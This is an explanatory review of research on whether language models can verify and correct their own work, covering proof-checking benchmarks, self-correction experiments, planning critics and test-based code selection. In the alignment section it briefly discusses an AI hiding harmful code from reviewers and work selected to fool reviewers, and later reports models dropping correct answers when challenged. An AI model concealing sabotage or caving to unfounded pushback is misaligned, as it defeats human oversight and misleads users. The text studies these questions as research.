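Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap closed because the models in that test were trained on enough text about those facts. This explanation is not very convincing, because even the largest model got most of the questions wrong. It could hold only if the model had learned nearly every fact either well or hardly at all.

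### Claims that nothing better exists

Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check that it works. This quick check covers only the pages a visitor tries, and confirming that the site has no bugs is far harder.

A single valid colouring proves that a graph can be coloured with three colours, but proving that it can't means showing that every possible colouring fails. Sometimes a short argument is enough. For example, if four corners are all joined to one another, they need four colours. But other graphs need four colours without containing such a group, such as a ring of five corners all joined to a sixth in the middle. The ring uses up three colours and leaves none for the centre. Nobody knows a form of argument that is short for every graph that can't be coloured with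 three colours, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

Claims that an answer is the best possible have the same difficulty. A verifier can check the length of a round trip through 20 cities by adding up 20 distances. To check that the trip is the shortest, it has to rule out about 61 quadrillion others. Good programs can exclude large groups of trips at once, but no known method is fast on every map. Similarly, a verifier that only follows a plan's steps can confirm that the plan works, but not that it has the fewest steps, so it will accept any working plan, however long.

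A single failing input proves that a program has a bug. But a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far too many to test. Rice's theorem also shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program does what it should. Programmers can still prove that particular programs are correct, but someone has to find each proof.

A verifier can often support a rejection with evidence, such as a failing input or a shorter route, but has no comparable evidence when it accepts. The generator can help by supplying evidence with its answer. For example, if it claims that a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, no known method can confirm this from the number alone in a reasonable time, but a verifier that also receives the two primes can check the claim quickly.

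### Learning to check without learning to solve

Even when checking a solution takes less computation than finding one, a model won't necessarily learn to check first. But *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, even when it uses the same probabilities for both tasks.

They studied implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards and $\beta$ is a positive constant, the score of answer $y$ to problem $x$ is

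$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The model also generates answers from $\pi$, so a higher score for an answer makes the model more likely to produce it. It was natural to suppose that such a model could score correct answers highly only by learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues call the model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one. They prove that it can meet this standard even if, for the set $C(x)$ of correct answers,

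$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \;\leq\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

To rank answers perfectly, a model need only increase its chance of generating a correct one by a constant factor. If we multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the wrong answers unchanged, and rescale so that the total is 1, each correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ more than each wrong one, because the rescaling affects all answers equally. If $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 10 and the model originally produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, it will now do so about once in 100 million, so it will still almost never solve the problem.

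The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce it, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every node once and return to the start. Finding one is NP-complete, while checking one only requires following the route. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new graphs, it scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to generate Hamiltonian cycles, it didn't produce any, even for the graphs it had trained on.

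This separates the two abilities very clearly, but it isn't self-verification. The training labels came from outside the model, and the wrong routes were prepared examples, not the model's own attempts. The score also comes from comparing the model's probabilities before and after training, not from asking it for a verdict.

### Long proofs in ordinary language

Proofs should be easy to check, because a verifier can go through them line by line. A program can do this if the proof is in a formal language. But a proof in ordinary language may include a step without justifying it, and the verifier then has to find the missing argument or show that there isn't one.

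In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find such errors. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in all. Most of the problems had no short final answer that a verifier might already know. Specialists spent over 500 hours marking the steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 42% of the steps wrong.

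The 29 verifiers differed mainly in how many errors they caught. GPT-5 accepted about 94% of correct steps and caught about 79% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97% and caught 44%, while GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and caught only 14%. (These rates are derived from two kinds of average that Pandit and colleagues report, assuming each model leaned towards accepting.) Weak verifiers passed nearly everything, which older tests had not shown. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to score solution steps got 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with easier problems and weaker generators, but 37.3 on the same task here.

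Claude Sonnet 4 judged proofs much better than it wrote them. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct, but when verifying whole solutions, it accepted about 98% of the correct ones and caught about 59% of the flawed ones. If the same rates applied to its own proofs, keeping only those it accepted would raise the share of correct proofs from 6% to about 12%, so most would still be wrong.

A single error makes a proof invalid, and a verifier may find it on only one reading in several. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model check each proof repeatedly and reject it if any check finds a flaw. In their most efficient version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 competition solutions with human grades, this raised the share of flawed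 proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. A majority vote among the checks barely helped, because most checks miss a subtle error. Repeated checking can take a lot of computation. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write and check proofs, runs 64 checks on every candidate proof.

Some of the proofs that these verifiers rejected had been marked correct by human graders but did contain errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 such disagreements for GPT-5 and found serious errors in nine proofs, minor slips in another nine, and no basis for the objection in two. For a much smaller Qwen3 model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The researchers were assessing their own method, so an independent review would be useful, but such benchmarks probably now understate what the best verifiers can do.

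### Models that produce better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can be good at producing things without being equally good at understanding them. People, by contrast, can usually follow an argument or appreciate a picture long before they could make one as good. Experiments on language and images supported the hypothesis, though the results varied with the task.

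The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't require a model to judge worse than it generates. Suppose people write a good answer 50% of the time and judge answers correctly 90% of the time, while a model manages 70% and 80%. The model fits the paradox because it writes better than people and judges worse, but using its judgments to filter its answers might still improve them.

Results for newer models are mixed. In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 was the best of the three generators at writing complete proofs and the best of the 29 verifiers, so its two abilities seem to have grown together. GPT-4.1 is closer to the paradox, since it writes mathematics fluently but misses six of every seven wrong steps. These results can't show whether the paradox still holds, though, because no people did both tasks for comparison. Davidson and colleagues, whose own results go against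 the paradox, think different kinds of task may explain the conflict, but they leave the question open.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about the same question. Some hope to have AI systems do much of the research while people judge the results, which would save effort only if judging research is easier than doing it.

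In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that checking work is easier than doing it. He begins with the complexity class NP and then turns to everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the work takes. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agree on 77% of decisions. He adds that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, people who solved the problem themselves could not convince anyone else.

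The conference figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random will agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are right, and Leike claims only that reviewers can judge what gets into the conference. One exception he gives to his principle is that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also doubts that reviewing code is easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, which might be the case when an AI system wrote the code and could have hidden something harmful in it.

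John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that the appeal to NP is close to circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Defenders of the principle reply that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answers that this fails against an author who looks for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. His opponents respond that nobody could write papers to that standard either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegation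 useful.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how harmful a missed error would be, and whether any process selects for errors that the reviewer will miss. This selection can happen without a malicious author. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier statement of the proposal, objected that if people optimise research to convince reviewers, they also select for research that fools reviewers. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and a reviewer accepts every sound proposal and 1% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer will accept the sound one and about ten flawed ones. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect when their verifier had too many solutions to choose from.

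Checking may be easier in some parts of alignment research than in others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes this point and suggests first automating the research that is easiest to evaluate. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes giving the reviewer an AI assistant that points out possible bugs, because confirming a bug is much easier than finding one. This should help with every bug the assistant reports, but the reviewer still has no quick way to check whether it has found them all.

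## Can a model correct its answer by criticising it without outside feedback?

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced *Self-Refine*, in which one model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments. They argued that a model "can often provide useful feedback and improve its own output" even when its first attempt falls short. The method improved the style and quality of text, but they reported little improvement in mathematics.

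*Language Models Can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) also reported that self-correction improved reasoning, adding about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) reported gains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments and found that the gains depended on giving the program the correct answers.

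### Self-correction without the answer key

Both reasoning experiments had used oracle labels, which show whether an answer matches the known correct one. After each attempt, a program asked the model for a revision only if its answer was wrong. The model never revised a right answer, so accuracy could not fall.

Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains with labels. Then they removed the labels, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Two rounds of review and revision took five calls to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

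| Model and test | First answer | With labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
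| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Without labels, no model's accuracy rose above that of its first answers, but how far accuracy fell is less certain. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo answered only 200 GSM8K questions, so GPT-4's drop to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers, and GPT-4-Turbo's drop to 90.0% means three fewer. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The evidence that review didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm, except where accuracy fell sharply, as it did for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA.

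The gains with labels are also weak evidence that the model can correct itself. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If a program were told when GPT-3.5's answer was wrong and tried two of the other four options at random, it would find the right one half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with labels.

A model can change a correct answer to a wrong one when it reviews its work. In one GSM8K question, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model has to work out how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when asked to review this, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer instead. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, but the answers it changed went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

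The prompt may have encouraged this, because "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, which reduced the losses but never improved accuracy. When asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K, or one question. Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds.

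### Debate against voting, and better first prompts

Revision also takes several model calls, and the same number of calls could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues made this objection to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which Du, Li and colleagues had copies of one model read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate slightly outperformed majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. But the vote used three answers, while three copies debating for two rounds produce nine.

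Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting on GSM8K, using an early version of GPT-3.5 that was right 76.7% of the time with a single answer. With six answers each, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. A second round of debate brought the total to nine answers but left accuracy at 83.0%, while voting with nine answers reached 88.2%. They interpret debate as a kind of vote in which the model does the counting, and conclude that counting the answers directly works better. The experiment covers only one old model and one test, but it shows why comparing debate with a single answer isn't enough.

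Their remaining criticism concerns the first prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing concepts, so the model had better instructions for the revision than for the first attempt. With GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first attempt included 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

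People often forget to state a requirement, so a second prompt that lists them all can be useful. But the improvement then comes from the person who wrote the list.

### A critic, a checker, or more attempts

Stechly and colleagues ran a longer test on GPT-4, with up to 15 rounds and puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, for example by multiplying 1, 1, 4 and 6. Another task was graph colouring. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones, such as "succumb" for putting a block down.

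GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, its criticism went into the next prompt along with every earlier attempt. The researchers then replaced the critic with a sound verifier and varied how much feedback it gave GPT-4. Finally, they removed the feedback and resent the original question until the sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 of each kind.

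| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, names first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, names every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
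| Up to 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote among 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Most of the gain came from making many attempts and having a checker that stopped the process once one was correct. Fresh attempts did about as well as attempts guided only by the feedback "wrong", and they used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with each round. GPT-4 could evidently produce correct answers to many more problems than it solved on the first try, but neither its own criticism nor a majority vote could identify them.

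Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback made very little difference holds for three of the tasks, but not for Blocksworld. There, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts. GPT-4 could clearly use specific, correct criticism of a plan.

When GPT-4 did the checking, its errors differed a great deal between tasks:

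| GPT-4 as verifier | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, including its right answers, and the loop usually ended on some later, worse attempt. Blocksworld is the one task where it accepted most correct plans and self-criticism raised the score. (The Blocksworld figures need some caution. The published error counts imply that 82% of GPT-4's verdicts were right, but the stated accuracy is 71.8%.)

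The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. By a rough calculation from these error rates, GPT-4 would have solved more than 10 of the 100 puzzles if it had sampled fresh answers until it accepted one, yet the loop solved three. The researchers apparently measured the error rates on prepared solutions, and GPT-4 may have been worse at rejecting its own wrong answers. Its criticism may also have misled later attempts. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited edges that didn't exist, and in Game of 24 it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and rejected it anyway.

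### Finding an error and repairing it

To correct an answer, a model has to find the error and then repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of simple puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to put four words in alphabetical order and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Such errors are easy to see, and the people marking them almost always agreed.

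The models had much more difficulty finding the errors. GPT-4 did best, but it identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in only 53% of cases. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, was right in at most 25%. Having the models judge each step separately caught more errors but also produced more false alarms in error-free solutions, probably because each extra judgement is another chance to flag a correct step.

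For the repair test, a program took PaLM 2 back to the marked step, had it write a different one, and let it continue from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. When the program went back to a randomly chosen step instead, it repaired between 5% and 22%. Knowing the error's location helped a lot, but retrying from a random step achieved between 30% and 60% of the same gain, so "can correct them" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

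The procedure also spoiled some right answers, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, it repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that this would raise a model from 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one from 99% to 92.8%, because the more accurate model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. They also simulated less reliable information about where the mistake was. On most of the puzzles, repairs began to outweigh losses once the location was right about 60–70% of the time. None of the models they tested located mistakes that accurately overall.

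Newer models are better at finding errors, as GPT-5's results show on the competition proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected. But those proofs came from three different models, so GPT-5 was mostly finding other models' mistakes.

### "Are you sure?"

Models also abandon right answers when they are challenged without being given a reason. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

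The wording of the challenge made a large difference. The models changed 27% of their answers and lost 8 points after a plain "Are you sure?", but changed 57% and lost 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second challenge carries some information, since a person who disagrees might know something, and a model that ignored disagreement would have its own problems. The plain question carries no information about the answer, so the 8-point loss is the better measure of what happens when a program routinely asks a model to reconsider.

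All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. But because it started at 88.4% accuracy, it needed to correct wrong answers at 7.6 times the rate it spoiled right ones to avoid losing accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and would have fallen even if every change to a wrong answer had corrected it.

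Models can also leave their own errors uncorrected. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models that corrected the error in the user's message often failed to correct it in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures, so the models must have been able to recognise the error but hadn't checked for it. Tsui attributes the failures to the examples used to train such models, which are mostly polished answers and rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it.

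These experiments suggest that a model's judgment of an answer depends partly on who appears to have written it and on how the prompt asks about it. Prompting the model to doubt its answer every time will help it catch errors it would otherwise miss, but will also make it abandon some correct answers.

### When does correction work?

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself using only feedback it was prompted to write, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Correction worked when the model received reliable outside feedback, or when developers had trained it extensively to correct itself.

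A task suits self-correction when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for instance when the answer splits into parts that the model can check one at a time, such as the names in a list or the moves in a plan. In Blocksworld, the one task in which GPT-4's self-criticism had helped, checking whether the next move is legal takes very little reasoning if the positions of the blocks are known.

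### Checking a plan one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with a more careful prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. The prompt contains the rules of the domain and tells the model to look up each action's preconditions, check that they hold, then apply the action and write down the new state. The model judges the plan only after the last action. If it finds a fault, the plan and the criticism go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds.

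In one example, a plan puts block 3 on block 2 and block 5 on block 3. The next action, picking up block 2, fails the check because the written record shows that block 3 is still on top of it.

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with models from late 2024. The last column of the table shows the result when a program that checks plans exactly replaced the critic.

| Model and task | First plan | After self-criticism | With exact checker |
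|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld (3–5 blocks) | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, Blocksworld (3–5 blocks) | 42.8% | 64.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Blocksworld (3–5 blocks) | 68.0% | 89.5% | – |

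These gains are far too large to be noise, and the model had no access to the answers. A majority vote among five checks raised Gemini's Blocksworld score to 89.3%, close to the score with the exact checker. Gemma 2, a much smaller model with 27 billion parameters, improved slightly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

Most of this gain came from the prompt. On a version with up to seven blocks, Gemini went from about 56% to 79.5% with the full prompt. It reached 74.4% when the prompt left out the rules of the domain, and 64.0% when it also left out the numbered procedure. When the prompt only asked it to evaluate the plan carefully by reasoning step by step, it reached 57.5%, and nearly all the gain disappeared. That last prompt is close to the general requests for review that Huang and colleagues used, and it produced a similar result.

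The two planning studies also differ in how they presented the problems. Stechly and colleagues described them to GPT-4 in ordinary English, while Bohnet and colleagues used a formal planning language and put 16 worked examples in the planning prompt. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with the earlier study's critique templates and a single worked example. In English, self-criticism raised accuracy from 20.3% to 29.7% when the model reasoned step by step, and hardly at all when it didn't. In the formal language, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0% with step-by-step reasoning and from 40.3% to 47.3% without it. Self-criticism therefore helped the newer model somewhat even with the old templates, but it helped much more when the problem was in a form that made each condition explicit.

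The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that self-criticism helps in ordinary Blocksworld, but their results differ on Mystery Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring or Game of 24.

The objection about weak first prompts still applies. The planning prompt included the rules but told the model to provide "only the plan", so the model could track the blocks' positions while criticising a plan but not while writing one. Tracking them from the start might have prevented many of the same errors, but the experiment didn't test this. The result shows that a model can check a plan reliably when it has a procedure to follow. It is weaker evidence that criticising a finished plan is better than planning carefully in the first place.

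### Going back to the first wrong step

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for reasoning in general, where most problems don't come with a list of preconditions. The model writes its solution one step at a time and marks the end of each step. If it judges the answer wrong, it names the first bad step, and a program deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from what is left. The researchers tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense.

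The first experiments used oracle labels, so the program told each model truthfully when its answer was wrong but not where. Accuracy rose by 20 to 40 points over ordinary answers. Some of this gain again came from eliminating options. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the smallest Llama model went from 20% to 63%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 53% on its first attempt. A model that is repeatedly told its answer to a four-option question is wrong will often reach the right option without understanding the science.

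The gains in mathematics can't come from eliminating wrong options, because most of those questions aren't multiple choice. But Samanta and colleagues did not compare their method with generating fresh answers until one was correct according to the labels. Two years earlier, that comparison had overturned the case for rich feedback. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a structured way of resampling.

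Their evidence that models can now locate errors is better. When a model wrote its solution in separate steps and went back to the step it had identified as wrong, the part it kept was free of errors in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when it had written continuous text. Starting again from an error-free part made a right answer two to four times as likely. Three stronger models judged whether the kept part was free of errors, but all three identified the same step only half the time, so the comparison between the formats is more reliable than the percentages.

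Without labels, the model had to judge its own answers, and the gains mostly disappeared. A single check flagged 68% of wrong answers and left 67% of right ones alone. The full loop corrected 6.2% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 10.9% of those that were right. At those rates, the loop raises accuracy only for a model that starts below 36%. Running nine checks per answer and revising only if all nine found it wrong reduced the share of right answers spoiled to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected to 3.5%, so the threshold barely changed.

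They then looked at how each run had ended. When a run began with a right answer and ended with the model accepting an answer, the final answer was wrong only 2.5% of the time. That rose to 51% when the model judged an answer wrong but couldn't find a bad step, and to 77% when it ran out of attempts. They therefore added a rule that returns the first answer in the last two cases. The table shows the rule's effect, using averages calculated from their results for all eight models and six sets of questions. Chain-of-Verification, one of the methods they compared with theirs, has a model write questions about its own solution and answer each one separately.

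| Method | First answer | After self-correction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 45.6% | 46.6% | +1.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 45.6% | 46.3% | +0.7 |
| One step at a time, no safeguard | 52.2% | 51.5% | −0.7 |
| One step at a time, with safeguard | 52.2% | 53.5% | +1.3 |

Samanta and colleagues report that their method outperforms the other two, and it finished about seven points ahead. Nearly all of that lead existed before correction, because writing one step at a time produced better first answers. Correction added 1.3 points, hardly more than Self-Refine added. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers seem to have chosen the safeguard after seeing results on the same questions.

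The set-up may also partly explain why the first answers were better. Ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, while solutions written in steps could have up to 100 steps. The largest differences were on AIME, a hard mathematics competition where long solutions are common.

### Models that already reason at length

The harm from revising without the safeguard was clearest in two of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. On AIME, the smaller model solved 61% of the problems at first, but only 30% after judging and revising its own answers. The larger one fell from 65% to 46%. With the safeguard, they finished at 63% and 67%, so it prevented these losses, but the revisions it allowed raised each model's score by only two percentage points.

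Olmo-3.1-32B gained about as little in Zhang's tests, where it reviewed its answers without any special procedure. None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026. Those models find errors better but also make fewer of them, so self-review improves their accuracy only if it turns even fewer right answers into wrong ones.

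## When do tests and checks that a model writes for itself help?

Code has an advantage over most other answers because a computer can run it. But running a program shows only what it returns. In a self-written test, as with the median function earlier, the model has to supply the result the program should return. The test therefore compares two guesses by the same model, the program and the expected result. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If they agree, both are probably right, unless the model made the same mistake twice.

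### Choosing a program by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write both the programs and the tests, and used the tests to select a program. The method has five steps:

1. The model writes 100 programs for a problem.
2. The same model writes up to 500 tests for that problem. The researchers removed any worked examples from the description first, so the model couldn't copy them.
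3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
5. Each group gets a score, and the method returns any program from the group with the highest one.

If $S_x$ is the set of programs in a group and $S_y$ is the set of tests they pass, the score is

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

Suppose two programs written for the same task pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4 and ranks lower. The score counts agreement because programs can be wrong in many different ways, so wrong programs should rarely agree by chance.

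The table shows results for the strongest version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems, and the other benchmarks use problems from programming websites and competitions. The second column of figures comes from a simpler method that applies majority voting to code. It runs the programs on the same test inputs, ignores the expected outputs, and picks from the largest group of programs that return the same results.

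| Problems | One program | Largest group | CodeT | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | – | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | – | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | – | 2.1% | 13.9% |

Voting alone accounts for about 8 of the 19 points gained on HumanEval. The other 11 come from the expected outputs, so the model's guesses about what a function should return were useful even though the same model wrote the programs. On the hardest problems, CodeT found few of the correct programs that the model had written. Better tests helped weaker models a great deal. When InCoder, a smaller open model, used Codex's tests instead of its own, its MBPP score rose from 34.4% to 50.3%.

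Within a year, GPT-4 exceeded CodeT's HumanEval score with a single program per problem. Papers still use CodeT as a baseline. One of them, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), cut the number of tests to a fifth on longer competition problems because writing them took so much compute.

### When the test repeats the program's mistake

CodeT scores each group of programs by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. This score picked the correct group on one HumanEval problem and a wrong group on another. In the first, a function had to return true if every number in a list was below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly allowed numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, while the 61 correct programs passed only 218. CodeT chose the correct group because it was larger. In the second, a function had to sort a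 list in a direction that depended on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up all the values instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. The three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474.

In the sorting problem, many of the tests contained the same misreading as the programs. The precision formula shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose half of a model's programs are right, and a test passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 programs, 90 right and 20 wrong ones pass, so 82% of the passing programs are right. If the test instead passes 70% of the wrong programs because many of them share its misreading, 90 right and 70 wrong ones pass. Only 56% of the passing programs are then right, compared with 50% of all the programs.

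Writing more tests doesn't solve this if they share the misreading. If a second test has the original rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, 81 right and 4 wrong programs pass both, and precision rises to 95%. If the second test shares the misreading, it passes the same 70 wrong programs and rejects another tenth of the right ones, so precision falls to 54%.

### Repairing a program that fails

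Tests can also guide revision. In its programming experiments, *Reflexion* (Shinn et al.) had GPT-4 write a program and up to six tests. If the program failed a test, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and tried again with that explanation in the prompt. The process stopped once a program passed every test. GPT-4 received no information about the correct answers, unlike in the paper's HotpotQA experiment.

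The method raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Of the programs that passed all of GPT-4's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Of the programs that failed, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP, so most of the programs the method sent back for revision on MBPP were already correct.

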